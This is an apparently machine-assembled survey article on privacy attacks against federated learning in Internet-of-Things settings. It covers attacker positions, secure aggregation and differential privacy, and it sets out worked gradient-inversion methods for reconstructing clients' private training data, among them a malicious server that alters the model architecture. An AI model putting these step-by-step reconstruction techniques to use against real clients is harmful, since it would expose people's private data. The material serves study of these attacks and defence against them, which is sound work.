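# Attacks on federated learning in the Internet of Things: inference, poisoning and eavesdropping

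## Federated learning on constrained devices and the positions an attacker can hold

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the result. A coordinating server merges the results into one shared model and sends it back to the devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google described the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind, for tasks such as predicting the next word a user will type.

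The Internet of Things (IoT) is a loose term for sensors, electricity meters, wearables, cameras and industrial machines that collect data and send it over a network with little human involvement. It seems to be another natural setting for federated learning. Laidi, Merabtine and colleagues point out in *Federated Learning in IoT Environments* that such devices record location, heart rate and blood pressure, and together produce more data than is practical to send to a remote server.

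McMahan and colleagues argued that the update a device sends can never contain more information than its raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but the second depends on the model. They concede in a footnote that if the model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the update show exactly which words the user typed. A smart-home model whose inputs record which appliances switched on would presumably reveal the household's appliance use in the same way. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) write in *Federated Learning Privacy* that by 2018 the hope of privacy by design "had been effectively dashed", because several papers had shown a server reconstructing clients' data from their updates. How much this matters for a given meter or wristband depends on what it sends and who can see it.

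### One round of training

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Training means measuring the model's error on some data (the loss), working out in which direction each weight would have to move to change that error (the gradient), and moving the weights a small step the other way. The party that trains locally is the client, and the party that sends out the model and combines the results is the server, or aggregator. A round goes like this:

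1. The server picks a cohort, the clients whose results it will combine this time. McMahan and colleagues draw a random fraction of all clients. Zhao and colleagues put the usual number at 100 to 1,000 for phones and IoT devices, and at 5 to 10 when the clients are institutions such as hospitals.
2. The server sends every client in the cohort the current global model, wₜ.
3. Client k, which holds nₖ records, computes the gradient of its own loss Fₖ and takes a step, w ← w − η∇Fₖ(w), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. It may repeat this many times.
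4. The client sends its update to the server.
5. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data, and the result is the next global model.

Written for clients that send back their new weights wᵏₜ₊₁, the averaging rule of step 5 is

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wᵏₜ₊₁

where n is the number of records in the whole cohort.

Suppose three household meters with 100, 300 and 600 records train a model with one weight, currently 2.0, at a learning rate of 0.1. If their gradients are 4, −2 and 1, one step brings their weights to 1.6, 2.2 and 1.9. The server averages these, weighted by record count, to get 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.96. A plain average would have given 1.90, with the smallest household having as much influence as the largest. The formula doesn't check the record counts, so if the first meter claims 900 records instead of 100, its share rises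 from a tenth to a half and the new weight becomes 1.80.

The first meter can report its step in three forms, all called an "update": the gradient (4), the change in its weight (−0.4) or the full new weight (1.6). After a single step, anyone who knows the global model and the learning rate can convert between them, since (2.0 − 1.6) / 0.1 = 4. Someone who intercepts the update without the global model can do less with a gradient or weight change than with full weights, which are a working model they can run and query.

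In FedSGD, a client takes one training step per round on all of its data, while FedAvg lets it take several steps before it reports. Suppose the first meter takes a second step and finds a gradient of 3.2 at its new position. It ends at 1.28 and reports a change of −0.72. Dividing by the learning rate now gives 7.2, the sum of two gradients measured at different points, and the separate values of 4 and 3.2 cannot be recovered from that sum alone. Real clients take many more steps. A client with 600 records that goes through them five times in batches of 50 takes 60. Zhao and colleagues consider it a privacy advantage of FedAvg that only the first and last states of the model leave the device.

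### Gateways, peers and the limits of small devices

In the simplest arrangement, each device communicates directly with the server. IoT networks often put a gateway in between, which is a router or hub that connects small devices to the wider network. A gateway can do three jobs in federated learning. It may only pass updates along. It may aggregate the updates of the devices behind it and send the server one combined result, which Zhao and colleagues describe as hierarchical federated learning. Or it may be the client itself and train on readings that the sensors stream to it. Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT*, sketch a smart-metering system in which household sensors send fine-grained consumption data to gateways and on to the cloud. If the training moves to such a gateway, the raw data still leaves the sensor, and the gateway receives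 all of it.

The hierarchical design eases the privacy worry about a single central server, as Zhao and colleagues say, but it moves the server's privileged view to the aggregating gateways. A gateway in a home hallway or on a factory wall may be easier to break into than a data centre.

In some designs without a server, clients pass their models to one another in a ring or to randomly chosen partners, so each partner sees an individual client's model, as the server does in the standard design. Others post encrypted updates to a blockchain, which automates the aggregation. Laidi and colleagues note that "lazy" clients can copy other clients' updates and submit them as their own to collect rewards, and that the blockchain operations strain small devices.

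Constrained devices are limited first by memory, which must hold both the model and intermediate results during training. When all devices share one model, the weakest device determines how large it can be. Low processing power often rules out heavy cryptography, and Laidi and colleagues add that encrypted updates are hard to compress, so they take longer to send.

Energy is the next constraint. *Exploring Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Federated Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits the energy a device uses per round into computing, which grows with the amount of data and the number of local passes, and sending, which grows with the size of the model and shrinks as the link gets faster. Phones can avoid much of this constraint. McMahan and colleagues assume that a phone takes part only when it is charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and so treat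 the burden of computation as negligible. A battery-powered sensor has to draw on its battery for both computing and sending, which pushes its operator towards less data and fewer local steps. Each update then summarises fewer records, which should make those records easier for an attacker to reconstruct.

Bandwidth is tighter still. Laidi and colleagues say that updates are typically much smaller than the raw data. That is right for a camera but can be badly wrong for a meter, because the size of an update depends on the model and not on the data behind it. The smaller of McMahan and colleagues' first two digit-recognition networks has 199,210 weights, or about 0.8 megabytes at four bytes each. A meter that takes a reading every half hour collects about 70 kilobytes in a year. One update from a network of that size would be about eleven times larger than the meter's data for the year, and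 would take more than ten minutes to send over a long-range radio link running at ten kilobits per second. Operators therefore shrink updates, which also affects both attacks and protections.

Devices also lose their connections, so a server that plans for 100 updates may receive 60, some of them late. Zhao and colleagues list enough battery and a stable connection as conditions for taking part. An attacker's client with mains power and a steady link will meet these conditions more reliably than an honest sensor in a field, so it is likely to take part more often than its share of the population would suggest.

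The data also differ from client to client. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's records look like draws from one common pool. Household and machine data are usually non-IID. For example, one flat may be empty by day while another houses a night worker. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) argues that these differences make poisoning easier, because an attacker can exploit the skew in local updates, and help an attacker infer whose data were used in training. It also argues that non-IID data weaken some of the usual defences, including differential privacy.

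Finally, attackers can get physical access to the devices. People usually carry their phones with them, but a meter or a roadside sensor can hang unattended for years. An attacker who opens one and extracts its keys can join the training as a legitimate client. The attacker is then no longer limited by the device's hardware, and can compute updates on any machine and send them under the device's identity.

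### Who the attacker is

Zhao and colleagues classify attackers by whether they are the server or a client, and by whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol, for instance by altering the model it sends out. Clients can also be honest-but-curious or malicious. Laidi and colleagues add outsiders, including eavesdroppers on the communication channel and people who use the finished model.

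Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, argue that the distinction between passive and active attackers describes the phase of the process more than the attacker, since any client can alter its local model during training and none can do so before or after. This is a good point about clients, but the distinction still matters for servers, because a passive server leaves no trace, while an active one has to send out a model that a careful client might in principle notice is odd.

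Two surveys define the terms for an attacker's knowledge differently. Laidi and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it can read the model's weights and structure, black-box if it sees only the outputs, and grey-box if its access falls in between. Li and colleagues define white-box as access to the weights of the current round, and grey-box as access to the weights at some particular state, possibly an old one. They regard grey-box as the most general setting because every participant receives the global model. An ordinary client is therefore a white-box attacker in Laidi's survey and usually a grey-box attacker in Li's, so two papers that report success under "grey-box" conditions may have assumed different levels of access.

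| Position | Passive or active | What the attacker knows | Clients controlled | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Passive | Global model in every round; each client's update, unless a protocol hides it | None | Infer clients' data |
| Malicious server | Active | The same, and it chooses which model each client receives | None, or invented clients | Extract clients' data; bias the model |
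| Gateway that relays | Either | Size and timing of traffic; the updates too if encryption ends at the gateway | None, though it can block or delay those behind it | Infer data; tamper |
| Gateway that aggregates or trains | Either | Individual updates, or the raw readings, of the devices behind it | In effect, all devices behind it | Infer data; corrupt the model |
| Curious client | Passive | Successive global models and its own data | One or a few | Infer what the other clients hold |
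| Malicious client | Active | The same; sometimes also the server's aggregation rule | One, up to a large fraction | Degrade the model; plant a backdoor; provoke leaks |
| Eavesdropper | Passive | Traffic, encrypted or not | None | Infer data or activity |
| Interceptor on the link | Active | Traffic it can alter | None | Replace or corrupt updates |
| User of the finished model | Passive | Outputs, sometimes the weights | None | Infer who or what was in the training data |

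Attackers often work together. A server may collude with some clients, and malicious clients may agree on a joint strategy, which Li and colleagues expect to do more damage than the same number of clients working separately. Attackers' outside knowledge ranges from none to a dataset that overlaps with the victim's.

The malicious fraction is the share of all clients, not just those in one round's cohort, that the attacker controls. With 1,000 clients, ten of them malicious, and random cohorts of 100, the attacker has one client per round on average and none in about a third of rounds. In an experiment where every client takes part in every round, the attacker has the same number of clients each time, so the threat is steadier.

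### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Three protections change what an attacker in each position in the table can see. The most ordinary is encrypting the link, which stops an eavesdropper from reading updates. Zaman and colleagues warn that the traffic pattern of encrypted updates still leaks information, and the server can still read the updates because it holds the key.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. Suppose client A has the value 5 and client B has 9. They agree on a random mask that the server does not know, say 73, and everyone calculates modulo 100, so that 100 counts as 0. A adds the mask and sends 78. B subtracts it and sends 9 − 73 = −64, which is 36 modulo 100. The server cannot work out either value from one masked number, because every mask was equally likely. It adds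 78 and 36 to get 114, which is 14 modulo 100, the correct sum. With more clients, every pair shares its own mask, and each client sends its update plus or minus all the masks it shares. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017) builds the protocol on this idea. The clients exchange public keys through the server, derive a secret seed for each pair that the server cannot compute, and expand each seed into a mask as long as the update.

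If B goes offline after A has sent 78, the mask stays in the sum and ruins it. To fix this, each client splits its secret key into shares beforehand and distributes them among the others, so that a large enough group can help the server rebuild the missing masks. But if B was only slow, its update arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, and the server can read it. As *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains in reviewing the protocol, each client therefore adds a second, private mask. The server collects shares of the private mask for clients that answered, or shares of the pairwise secret for clients that dropped out. Honest clients never hand over both for the same client. Privacy in sensor networks, where updates are often late, depends heavily on this second mask.

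In the two-client example, A can subtract its own 5 from the published total to get B's 9, so the protection is weak in a small cohort or against a server that colludes with most of the clients. Bonawitz and colleagues prove one version secure against honest-but-curious parties and another, with an extra round of messages, against active ones. The second version needs a registry of identities, because otherwise a server could invent clients and group a victim with fake ones whose masks it knows. Neither proof limits what the sum itself reveals, and a server that alters the model can make the sum reveal a lot.

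Differential privacy addresses that remaining problem. It is a property of a randomised procedure M, here the procedure that turns the clients' data into a published model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, where the formal guarantee is very weak. The choice of unit matters as much as ε. If the unit is one record, the guarantee covers only a single half-hour reading, whereas a guarantee for one client covers a household's whole history, which is what most people would want from a meter.

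Differential privacy in federated learning takes two steps. The first, clipping, shortens every update that exceeds a set length c. With c = 1, for example, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping prevents any client from moving the sum of the updates by more than c. The second step adds random noise, usually Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ times c, large enough to obscure a change of that size. The privacy guarantee weakens with every round in which the same client takes part, so a long training run needs more noise per round to keep the same total ε.

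Which attackers the noise stops depends on who adds it. If the server adds it once, to the sum, the devices have to trust the server. If the devices add it themselves before sending, they do not have to trust anyone, but the noise accumulates. With 100 devices each using the same σ as the server would, the average update is ten times as noisy. Secure aggregation limits who can see an individual update, while differential privacy limits how much any output can reveal.

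### What the IoT literature counts as a privacy threat

*Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning for Internet of Things* (ElZemity and Arief, 2024) is a good starting point for an overview of these attacks in IoT settings. ElZemity and Arief searched five databases (Scopus, IEEE Xplore, Wiley, ACM and Science Direct) for work published between 2017 and April 2024. They found 980 papers and added 30 by following references. After removing duplicates, they had 970 papers. They excluded 715 based on title and abstract, read the remaining 255 in full, and kept 49.

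Their table of threats has 27 entries; other selected papers appear only among the defences. The last column below counts the papers described in the review's one-sentence summaries as devising or analysing an attack rather than proposing a protection.

| Threat | Meaning in the review | Papers | Described as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Deducing membership, properties or features of the data | 10 | 6 |
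| Poisoning | Manipulating training data or updates | 4 | 2 |
| Backdoor | Planting hidden behaviour in the model | 4 | 2 |
| Eavesdropping | Intercepting data in transit | 3 | 0 |
| Sybil | Joining under many false identities | 3 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | Rebuilding inputs from gradients or weights | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient leakage | Learning about data from shared gradients | 1 | 0 |

Eleven of 27 is a rough count, and a paper on a defence will often run an attack to test that defence. Still, the table counts how often authors considered a threat, not how often anyone made the attack work on IoT devices.

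The small numbers at the bottom, which ElZemity and Arief read as "significant research gaps", also need care. Their search string required words for IoT and for limited resources, and the title had to contain "federated learning". This filter excludes most of the general literature on reconstructing data from gradients, which Zhao and colleagues trace back to 2018. The gap is real, but it lies in transferring known attacks to sensors and meters. The categories also overlap, since gradient leakage and reconstruction describe much the same act. The review places reconstruction in the deployment phase, although its own definition has the attacker working from updates shared during training.

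The gap between the threats described and the attacks demonstrated is widest for eavesdropping. None of the three papers in this category provides evidence on whether an outsider can learn anything from federated updates in transit. Zheng and colleagues open with the danger that an eavesdropper intercepts raw data on its way to an edge server, and they propose federated learning as the answer. Their algorithm chooses which devices train and how much transmit power each gets, and it improves the ratio of accuracy to energy by 51.8% over the best earlier method. The variables in their system model include battery charge, bandwidth and channel quality, but the model has no eavesdropper. *Intrusion Detection Based on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for the Industrial IoT*, by Skarmeta, Hernandez Ramos and colleagues (2023), starts from the concern that shared gradients and weights leak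 information. ElZemity and Arief describe it as an evaluation of differential privacy in training an intrusion detector, so the intruders are what the model is meant to detect. The third paper, by Matheu and colleagues, is according to the review a federated system for detecting cyberattacks in smart cities, combined with manufacturer usage descriptions, files stating what network traffic a device should produce.

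Poisoning attacks are real, but it is unclear why they count as attacks on privacy. A client that sends false updates damages the integrity of the model and does not obviously learn anything. Zhao and colleagues write that such behaviour "does not directly infringe on privacy", and Li and colleagues classify poisoning as harm to the model's usefulness, separate from inference, inversion and eavesdropping. ElZemity and Arief include poisoning in their list because they define it as leading to wrong outputs "or leaking specific data characteristics". They also searched for papers matching "Privacy" or "Threat", so a paper about threats to accuracy could qualify.

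The second half of their definition has some support. A client can poison the model to make it reveal more about other clients' data, and in one paper in the review, Wang and colleagues do this to infer properties of the training data unrelated to the learning task. But the review lists that paper under inference. Judging by their descriptions, the four papers under poisoning deal with corrupting the model or preventing its corruption, not leaks.

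## Reconstructing training data from a client's update

Gradient inversion reconstructs a client's training inputs from the update the client sends. The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server, or a gateway that aggregates updates for the devices behind it. Either can store updates and try to invert them later. The result can range from an exact copy of the data to noise, depending on the model and how the client trained.

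### One layer and one record

In a fully connected (or linear) layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the bias. With two inputs it computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Let c stand for the rate at which the loss L changes as z changes. The chain rule then gives the gradient for each weight and for the bias:

∂L/∂w₁ = c · x₁,  ∂L/∂w₂ = c · x₂,  ∂L/∂b = c

Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias gradient cancels c and leaves the input.

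Suppose a record consists of the values 0.3 and 0.8, and the bias gradient is 0.5. The update then contains 0.15 and 0.40 for the two weights and 0.5 for the bias. Anyone who reads it can recover the record by calculating 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.40 / 0.5 = 0.8, without knowing the weights, the label or the rest of the network. Sending weight changes instead of gradients makes no difference, because the learning rate multiplies all three numbers and cancels in the division. Extra local steps of plain gradient descent on this one record don't protect it either, because each step changes the weights by 0.3 and 0.8 times the change in the bias.

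*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for the division to recover a record. The layer must be the first in the network, because the division returns that layer's input, and exactly one record must have activated the neuron. Suppose a second record, (0.9, 0.2), also activates it, with c = 0.3. The gradients then add up to 0.42, 0.46 and 0.8, and the division gives 0.525 and 0.575, a mixture of 62.5% of the first record and 37.5% of the second. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the weights in such a mixture always sum to one if the attacker scales the gradient correctly. An attacker can use this to narrow a search for the separate records.

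The division can sometimes recover single records from larger batches too. Many networks pass each neuron's result through a ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A record that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient, so in a wide layer some neurons will have gradients that come from only one record in the batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, use each record recovered from such a neuron to help recover the next. Suppose another neuron responded only to the first record above. The attacker recovers (0.3, 0.8) from it, works out the label, and uses the global model to calculate that this record contributed 0.15, 0.40 and 0.5 to the mixed neuron. Subtracting these from 0.42, 0.46 and 0.8 leaves 0.27, 0.06 and 0.3, and the division now gives the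 second record, (0.9, 0.2).

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report recovering 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, and a complete batch of 64 from a tabular dataset, using a single round of FedSGD and without altering the model. The best earlier method for a passive attacker was limited to about 65 records for a layer of the same width. Their attack needs a network whose first layer is fully connected and followed by a ReLU. The division doesn't apply directly to most image models, because they start with a convolution, which slides small filters across the picture. Models for short rows of sensor readings often start with a fully connected layer.

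### Searching for an input that fits

Where the attacker cannot calculate the input, it can search for one. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in 2019, and it works like this:

1. The attacker starts from a guess, usually random noise.
2. It runs the guess through the global model and computes the gradient the guess would have produced.
3. It measures how far that gradient is from the client's.
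4. It changes the guess slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and goes back to step 2.

Guo and colleagues repeat this 24,000 times per attack. In the form used by Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the attacker looks for

x̂ = argminₓ [ 1 − ⟨g(x), g\*⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ · ‖g\*‖) ] + λ · TV(x)

where g\* is the client's gradient and g(x) is the gradient the guess x would produce. The part in square brackets is the cosine distance. It is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Because it ignores length, a guess whose gradient is half as long but has the right direction counts as a perfect match.

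TV(x) is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. A row of pixels with brightness 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 has a total variation of 0.1, and a row with 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 has 1.2. Photographs are mostly smooth, so this term steers the search away from noise. Zhu and colleagues used the ordinary Euclidean distance without a total variation term, and showed their attack on a small, shallow network. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues changed the distance and added the total variation term, and their attack worked on larger images and deeper networks. Valadi and colleagues remark that the core of the objective has hardly changed since 2019.

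Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the model's internal values by their mean and variance over the current batch, can give the attacker a further clue. The client keeps running averages of these statistics and often sends them with its update. By default, each new running average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's value. Earlier attacks compared the guess with these running averages, which came mostly from the server's last broadcast. Valadi and colleagues instead recover the current batch's statistics. If the server sent out a mean of 2.0 and the client returns 2.1, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. The attacker can then penalise any guess whose internal values don't have that mean. The calculation is exact only when the client took a single training step and the attacker knows the proportions used in the average.

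Attackers usually work out the label before they reconstruct the input. For a classifier with the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient at each output is the probability the model gave to that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third class correct, the gradients are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, and the only negative gradient identifies the label. Recovering labels is harder when several records in a batch share a label. Guo et al. and Valadi et al. both give the attacker the labels, which favours the attack.

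### Three families of attack

Guo and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Optimisation-based attacks run the search just described, generation-based attacks get their guesses from an image generator, and analytics-based attacks calculate the data directly, as in the division.

The generative attacks come in three forms. In the first, the attacker takes a pretrained generator and searches only over the short list of numbers it turns into an image, which is a much smaller search. The results look convincing, but Guo and colleagues found that they came almost entirely from the generator and the label, not the client's data. When they replaced the client's gradient with random noise and kept the correct label, the attack still produced plausible images of the right kind of object. When they used a generator trained on ImageNet to attack clients holding CIFAR-100 images, the output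 did not resemble the originals.

In the second form, the attacker adjusts the generator's own weights. This recovers actual pixels, but in the paper's tests it worked only on models with the sigmoid activation function, which few current models use. The paper's explanation is that the sigmoid is almost a straight line over the range where most of its inputs fell. In the third form, the attacker trains a separate network to turn gradients back into inputs, which requires a dataset similar to the victim's.

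Guo and colleagues define analytic attacks as those that rely on a malicious server, which alters the model so that each neuron responds to a single record. They consider these attacks impractical because clients can check for such changes. This objection does not apply to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's cascade, which is analytic but works on an unaltered model.

### Conditions that weaken the search

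Guo and colleagues tested each family of attacks on 64 images from each of four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (both 32 × 32 pixels), ImageNet (224 × 224 pixels) and CelebA, which contains celebrity faces. Their standard model was the image classifier ResNet-18, and they used Geiping's attack for the optimisation family.

Papers on these attacks often report three scores. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel error in decibels; 14 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 20% of the brightness range, and 26 dB to about 5%. SSIM compares local structure and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person, so a lower score is better for the attacker.

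Larger batches and larger images both made the reconstructions worse in experiments. Guo and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error with a term proportional to √(B·C·H·W), where B is the batch size and C, H and W are the image's colour channels, height and width. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies that term by seven, as does going from one image to 49. The experiments are better evidence than the bound, because an upper bound can grow without the error growing, and because the proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl), which is generally not true of searches through a deep network.

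Images are harder to reconstruct when labels repeat within a batch, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. With four CIFAR-10 images in a batch, the PSNR was 22.0 dB when all the labels differed, 20.0 dB when two images shared a label, 18.4 dB when three did and 14.0 dB when all four did. The gradient of one image had a cosine similarity of −0.03 with that of a batch without repeated labels, and 0.95 with that of a batch in which all four labels matched. In the second case, comparing gradients hardly distinguishes one image from the mixture. This attack should therefore be harder on a client whose non-IID data comes almost entirely from one class, although the label itself becomes obvious.

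Reconstruction worked better on an untrained model than on a trained one, whose gradients for different images are more similar. A client is therefore more exposed in the first rounds of training than in the last.

**Architecture.** Images were harder to reconstruct from deeper networks. Guo and colleagues got a worse reconstruction of one image from ResNet-50 than of 64 images from ResNet-18. They suggest that the search gets stuck more easily in a complicated network.

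Under FedAvg, the server sees only the model weights from before and after a client's local training steps. Guo and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-100. The first treated the whole update as a single gradient and got SSIM scores between 0.13 and 0.23. The second knew the client's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and simulated the client's training while searching for the data. It scored between 0.30 and 0.53. The third simulated the training with the wrong settings, and its scores mostly fell in between. However, two of its rows in the published table are identical in every figure, which is probably a copying error.

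From this they conclude that FedAvg by itself can resist the search. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because a server in federated learning normally prescribes the local settings, so a realistic attacker knows them. At a batch size of 16, this attacker's reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.51 after one pass and 0.53 after either two or five, so the extra passes gave no protection. The attacker did worst, with an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.37, when clients trained on one image at a time and therefore took the most steps per pass.

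Attackers are also getting better at reconstructing data from updates that cover several local training steps. Recent methods guess a path from the starting weights to the final ones, pick a point on it and match the gradient there. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) instead combines the gradients at several points along a curved path, which is closer to how the update was produced. It reports more faithful reconstructions on CIFAR-100 and on handwritten characters than the strongest earlier method of this type. This result only compares attacks with each other, so the reconstructions may still be unrecognisable.

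### Do modern image models still leak?

In a paper they have since revised, Valadi and colleagues test whether the search works on the models people deploy. Some of the researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a company that builds federated-learning software, so they have an interest in the answer. They make the test easy for the attacker in most respects. The client always takes a single step, on a single image in all but two experiments, and the attacker always knows the labels. For the ImageNet models, they tuned the attack's settings and ran it 30 times per model.

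They also built a diagnostic, the feasibility probe, because a failed attack is ambiguous. Either the gradient lacks the information or the search got lost. The probe follows a straight line from random noise x₀ to the client's true image x\*:

x(α) = (1 − α) · x₀ + α · x\*, with α running from 0 to 1

At points along this line, the probe compares how much the objective falls after a small step towards the true image with how much it falls after each of ten random steps of the same length. The score ν is the share of comparisons in which the random step lowers the objective more. A score near 0 means the objective favours the true image along the whole line, while a score near 1 means a search that starts from noise has nothing to guide it. The probe needs the true image, so it can help assess a system but is no use to an attacker. It takes about 4,000 passes through the model, while one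 run of the attack takes roughly 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation than a pass.

A low ν is necessary for a successful attack but doesn't guarantee one. At full ImageNet resolution the random steps were too weak to compete, so ν was 0 for every model and the probe was useless. The table lists the models' results. Batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics in training mode and fixed running averages in inference mode.

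| Model | Setting | ν | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, pre-activation | CIFAR-10, batch of 16, training mode | – | Recognisable content |
| ResNet18, post-activation | The same | – | Nothing meaningful |
| ResNet18, post-activation | Inference mode | – | Recognisable content |
| YOLOv8-nano (detector) | Training mode | 0.97 | Noise |
| YOLOv8-nano (detector) | Inference mode | 0.00 | Faint but visible structure |
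| RetinaNet (detector) | Training mode | 0.88 | Noise |
| RetinaNet (detector) | Inference mode | 0.68 | Noise |
| DETR (detector) | Both modes, which coincide | 0.91 | Noise |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T | Adapted to CIFAR-10 | 0.00 and 0.05 | Accurate images |
| ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T | Adapted to CIFAR-10 | 0.09 and 0.01 | Only as good as the starting guess |
| MaxViT-T | Adapted to CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | Only as good as the starting guess |
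| Swin-T | ImageNet, one image | 0 (uninformative) | Coarse structure and colours |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, two images | – | Almost only noise |
| SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, one image | 0 (uninformative) | Traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, one image | 0 (uninformative) | Noise |

The most surprising result is that the order of operations inside each ResNet18 block decided whether the attack worked. The two versions have the same depth, width and capacity. The pre-activation version normalises and applies the ReLU before the convolution, and its skip connection carries the block's input forward unchanged. The post-activation version does the convolution first and applies another ReLU after the skip connection rejoins. At ImageNet scale, SwinV2-T, which normalises at a later point than Swin-T, similarly leaked less, but the two models differ in other ways too.

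Valadi and colleagues think that normalisation explains much of the pattern. In training mode, the rescaling depends on the image the attacker is trying to reconstruct, which complicates the relation between image and gradient. In inference mode, the rescaling is a fixed multiplication and shift, which makes the search much easier. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because RetinaNet was resistant in inference mode too.

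Valadi and colleagues say the three detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture, are the first on which anyone tested gradient inversion. YOLOv8-nano leaked only in inference mode, which is not normally used for training. Even in that mode, the objective varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole line from noise to image, so at ordinary single precision the attack produced a uniform grey picture. A tester who used only single precision would have wrongly recorded the model as safe.

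To find out how much a learned prior could add, Valadi and colleagues started the search from the true image mixed with varying amounts of noise, a better starting point than any real attacker has. For the CIFAR-10 versions of Swin-T and SwinV2-T, the attack recovered the image from every starting point. For MaxViT-T, the LPIPS score rose from 0.014 when the search started at the true image to 0.131 when it started from noise. The gradient added little to the starting guess, and the researchers suspect that much of the remaining improvement came from the smoothing effect of the total-variation term.

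They conclude that image reconstruction by this kind of search is "improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations", even with a single image per update. But they tested only one image per setting, and chose the ImageNet picture because it was easy to reconstruct from Swin-T, so other models might have leaked more on other pictures. They judged success partly by eye, and in the ResNet18 experiment the scores don't separate success from failure. The best attack on the post-activation model counts as a failure with an SSIM of 0.041, while one on the pre-activation model counts as a success with 0.040. They also warn that small, low-resolution networks of the kind common in medical imaging resemble the models that leaked.

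Valadi and colleagues interpret their failed searches as evidence that the gradient doesn't contain the image in a form that matching could extract, and they argue that better algorithms will not help much without new sources of leakage. The exact methods are a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that recovering a batch of 128 large images should be hopeless, yet Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report recovering nearly all of such a batch when the first layer is fully connected. The gradient contained those images, but searching was the wrong way to extract them. No one has an equivalent calculation for Swin or YOLO, so the negative results hold for the attack that Valadi and colleagues ran, though they are weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

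### When the server chooses the architecture

A smaller update may still let an attacker reconstruct training data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large pretrained model by freezing its weights and training only small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. The client then uploads far less, which suits a slow link. For ViT-Small, a vision transformer with about 21 million weights, a rank of 128 leaves about 3.5 million numbers in the update. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the attacker still has many more equations than unknowns, but many of the equations are nearly redundant.

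Guo and colleagues found that attackers could reconstruct low-resolution images from LoRA updates but failed on ImageNet's larger ones, and that smaller pretrained models leaked less. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, had much more success with images of up to 128 × 128 pixels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and adds position embeddings, numbers that mark where each patch belongs. LoRA normally freezes these, so the update reveals little about position and the reconstructed patches come out shuffled. In Badiya and colleagues' attack, the server specifies a model with extra, trainable position embeddings in front of every layer after the first. The gradients for these embeddings reveal where things are in the picture. The attacker then searches with a pretrained image generator, using an earlier method called GIAS.

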